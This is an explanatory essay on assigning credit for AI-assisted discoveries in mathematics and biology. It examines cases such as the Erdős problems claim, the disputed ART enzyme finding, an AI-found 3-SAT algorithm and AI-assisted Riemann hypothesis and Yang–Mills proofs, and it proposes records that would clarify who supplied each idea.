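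The third step is also harder to establish than it looks, because it depends on what reached the model rather than on what was new to the world. A result that surprises every living specialist may still be in the training data, in a paper they have forgotten. The model may also never have seen a result that a biologist already has in unpublished notes.

### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website. Bloom replied that the post badly misrepresented what had happened. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the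 post.

The proofs in this case were already in those papers, and GPT-5 found them. That was useful, because a proof can be hard to find when an old paper gives it in passing or describes the result in unfamiliar terms. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and the post credited GPT-5 with inventing these.

When a model fetches papers, researchers can catch this mistake by checking a log of its searches. The mistake would be harder to notice if the model had learned one of the proofs in training and written it out in its own words, because there would be no search to log, and looking for matching phrases in the training data could miss the original.

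Anthropic says that Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. Claude then had subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task, download 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. A paper that Claude opened before it had the idea could have supplied the idea, but these papers were downloaded afterwards, so they could only have shown that someone else had found the result first.

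### An enzyme system found twice

A literature search can't find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA. In these viruses, the enzyme occurs with a series of repeated DNA sequences, a layout Anthropic compared to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what ART did.

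About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. Mestre's team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports Mestre's view that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

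The Copenhagen work could have contributed in several ways. Anthropic might have trained a model on the team's chats. Its biologists might have read the chats and put the idea into the agents' prompts. They might also have learned of the idea elsewhere, perhaps from a colleague or a talk, and steered the agents towards it. Or the work might have contributed nothing, since both groups were studying viral DNA and could have found the same pattern independently.

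Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. If both statements are accurate, neither training on the chats nor reading them explains the match. But the reply doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion, which is about how closely Anthropic's scientists directed the agents.

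"High-level direction" could cover very different amounts of help. To take two invented examples, scientists might tell agents to "look for unusual enzymes in viral DNA" or to "look for reverse transcriptases beside repeated sequences". Both instructions are short and neither names a particular virus, but the second gives away most of the discovery, leaving the agents to find examples of it. Scientists can also contribute after a search by choosing one promising result from hundreds of reports. To judge how much the agents did, we'd need the original instructions, any later messages, and the other candidates the agents put forward.

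The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because two competent searches should both find the pattern if it is real. If the agents had repeated an error from the Copenhagen notes, or used the same arbitrary cut-off to decide which sequences to include, that would be much stronger evidence.

The dispute about who found the pattern first is also separate from the question of ability. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre, the Copenhagen researcher, claims to have described it first in unpublished doctoral work. If that is true, but nothing from that work reached Claude or the people directing it, Mestre would deserve credit for the earlier discovery, and his work would not weaken Claude's search as evidence of ability. But if a scientist's instruction contained the idea, Claude's result would be weaker evidence,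 even if that scientist had been the first person to think of it.

### Earlier work inside a new proof

In some cases from mathematics, the whole answer was almost certainly new. One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables, grouped into clauses of up to three. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ greater than zero.

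*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which Anthropic contributed to the preprint server Hexagon, gives a method that needs only $2^{o(n)}$ steps. The notation means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. An exponent of $\sqrt n$ would qualify, for example, since it is only 100 when $n$ is 10,000. (This illustrates the notation, not the algorithm's actual running time.)

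According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. If nobody guided the model during the run, the main remaining question is what it took from earlier work.

The paper has 92 references, from Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on the complexity of proving theorems to research on tensors from 2026. They help a reader put the result in context and check it, but they don't show which papers helped Claude find it. The researchers and Claude may have added some only while improving the presentation. The 14 million tokens would be more informative, particularly if they show Claude trying one known technique, abandoning it and adapting another. They would still be imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning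 can leave out something that affected its answer.

Anthropic could also use influence functions to look for training documents that contributed to the discovery. If the model combined general techniques, we'd expect many documents to have each had a small effect, as Ruis and colleagues found for simple mathematics.

"No human input" also doesn't rule out help from the prompt. For instance, asking a model to refute a conjecture that many specialists believe tells it which side to work on, even with no hint about the method. The exact wording of the prompt would show whether Claude had this help.

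An internal model at OpenAI reached a similar result at about the same time. OpenAI published that result on 26 October, ten days after Claude found the core algorithm, so Claude can't have copied the published version. Earlier research may have brought the solution within reach of any sufficiently capable model, though the coincidence doesn't show which research.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows why the earlier work matters. Yang–Mills theory describes forces between some of the smallest particles, including the force that holds quarks together. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had shown that its quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's AI proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks.

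A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the announced theorem. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that the earlier work the construction builds on was "not properly credited".

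This criticism doesn't invalidate the proof, but it affects how much of the result we should attribute to the model. If earlier researchers had completed most of a construction and left one difficult gap, the model's contribution was to fill that gap. A reader who doesn't know about their work will credit the model with their part too. The missing credit also doesn't show that the model worked without their ideas, because it could have learned them in training without being able to name the source.

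Using other people's results is normal in mathematics, so it shouldn't count against a model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers on an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Gowers said the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, provided the paper identifies the mathematics it used.

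### Guidance in the conversation

Jarred, the person talking to Claude in the work on the zeta function, was not a mathematician. Anthropic says that Jarred mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress.

If Claude would have given up without those messages, an ablation that deleted them would show that they mattered a great deal, even though they contained no mathematics. A better test would replace each message with an automatic "continue". If Claude still found the result, it had needed a reason to persist but no ideas from Jarred.

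Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies very precise limits on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length.

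Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem, and guided Claude to a corresponding setting for the real one. After that, in Alpöge's words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The ideas in the toy problem had led them to examine chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge gives the example that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a length of $\sqrt X$, so a sum up to a million would call for a chain of about a thousand.

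Earlier work contributed too. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so one company's AI result apparently became prior work for another's within weeks.

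Quanta Magazine judges that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge's account supports this, but it is one participant's recollection. It doesn't show whether Claude would have found the same plan alone, or whether another mathematician could have used the plan without Claude. The full conversation would show who first wrote each idea and when, but finding out what would have happened without Alpöge would take new runs of the model.

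The formal proof is an unusually complete record of a different kind. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check that confirmed the proof and showed that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also compiled a census of the published results the proof uses.

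A census like this shows which results the theorem logically depends on, but not how anyone thought to combine them. Alpöge's analogy with the toy problem may have determined the whole strategy without appearing in the proof. The proof may also depend on a routine lemma that Claude could have replaced with another.

### Records that would help to assign credit

A byline is a poor substitute for such records. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI now publishes mathematical results under the company's name, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. These practices reflect different views about authorship. Authorship traditionally combines having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for mistakes, but a person can take responsibility for a proof without having thought of any of it.

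Hexagon asks contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. The 3-SAT paper is labeled "primarily AI-generated text" for the first and "some parts" for the second. These labels help a reader decide whom to ask about the proof, but neither shows where the ideas came from.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that authors disclose what they used AI for, such as finding literature, searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. These details would help with attribution. Guo also proposes judging the human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand.

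This rule has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If a mathematician and a model could each have supplied a lemma, the mathematician gets no credit for it, even if the model wasn't involved. A person's contribution to a finished paper would also shrink each time the tools improved. The rule may be a sensible way to decide which human skills are still scarce, but it doesn't identify who did the work.

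To find that out, researchers would need several records that companies rarely publish together:

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and message, with dates | Which ideas people supplied, and when |
| Searches and downloaded papers, in order | Whether a paper came before or after the idea |
| A searchable copy of the training data | Whether the answer, or something close to it, was already there |
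| Failed runs and rejected results | How often the model succeeds, and how much people selected |
| A saved copy of the model and its settings | Whether it succeeds again without a particular hint or paper |

Failed runs matter because companies announce their models' discoveries but not the problems their models failed to solve. A correct proof of a famous conjecture isn't a lucky guess, but one success doesn't show whether the model would solve half of similar problems or one in a thousand.

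Researchers can use the saved model to test the effect of human guidance directly. If it solves a problem in none of 20 runs when given only the question, but in 12 of 20 when also given a mathematician's plan, the plan clearly helped. If an older model fails all 20 times with the same plan, the newer model's ability mattered too. Success depended on both the plan and the model's ability, so these results can't be used to split credit for the proof between human and machine. The newer model might still be able to solve the problem alone, since a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.

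Tests based on a new discovery have to use a model that was trained before the discovery and can't access later web pages. Once a proof is public, newer models may learn it in training, and a search agent can download it.
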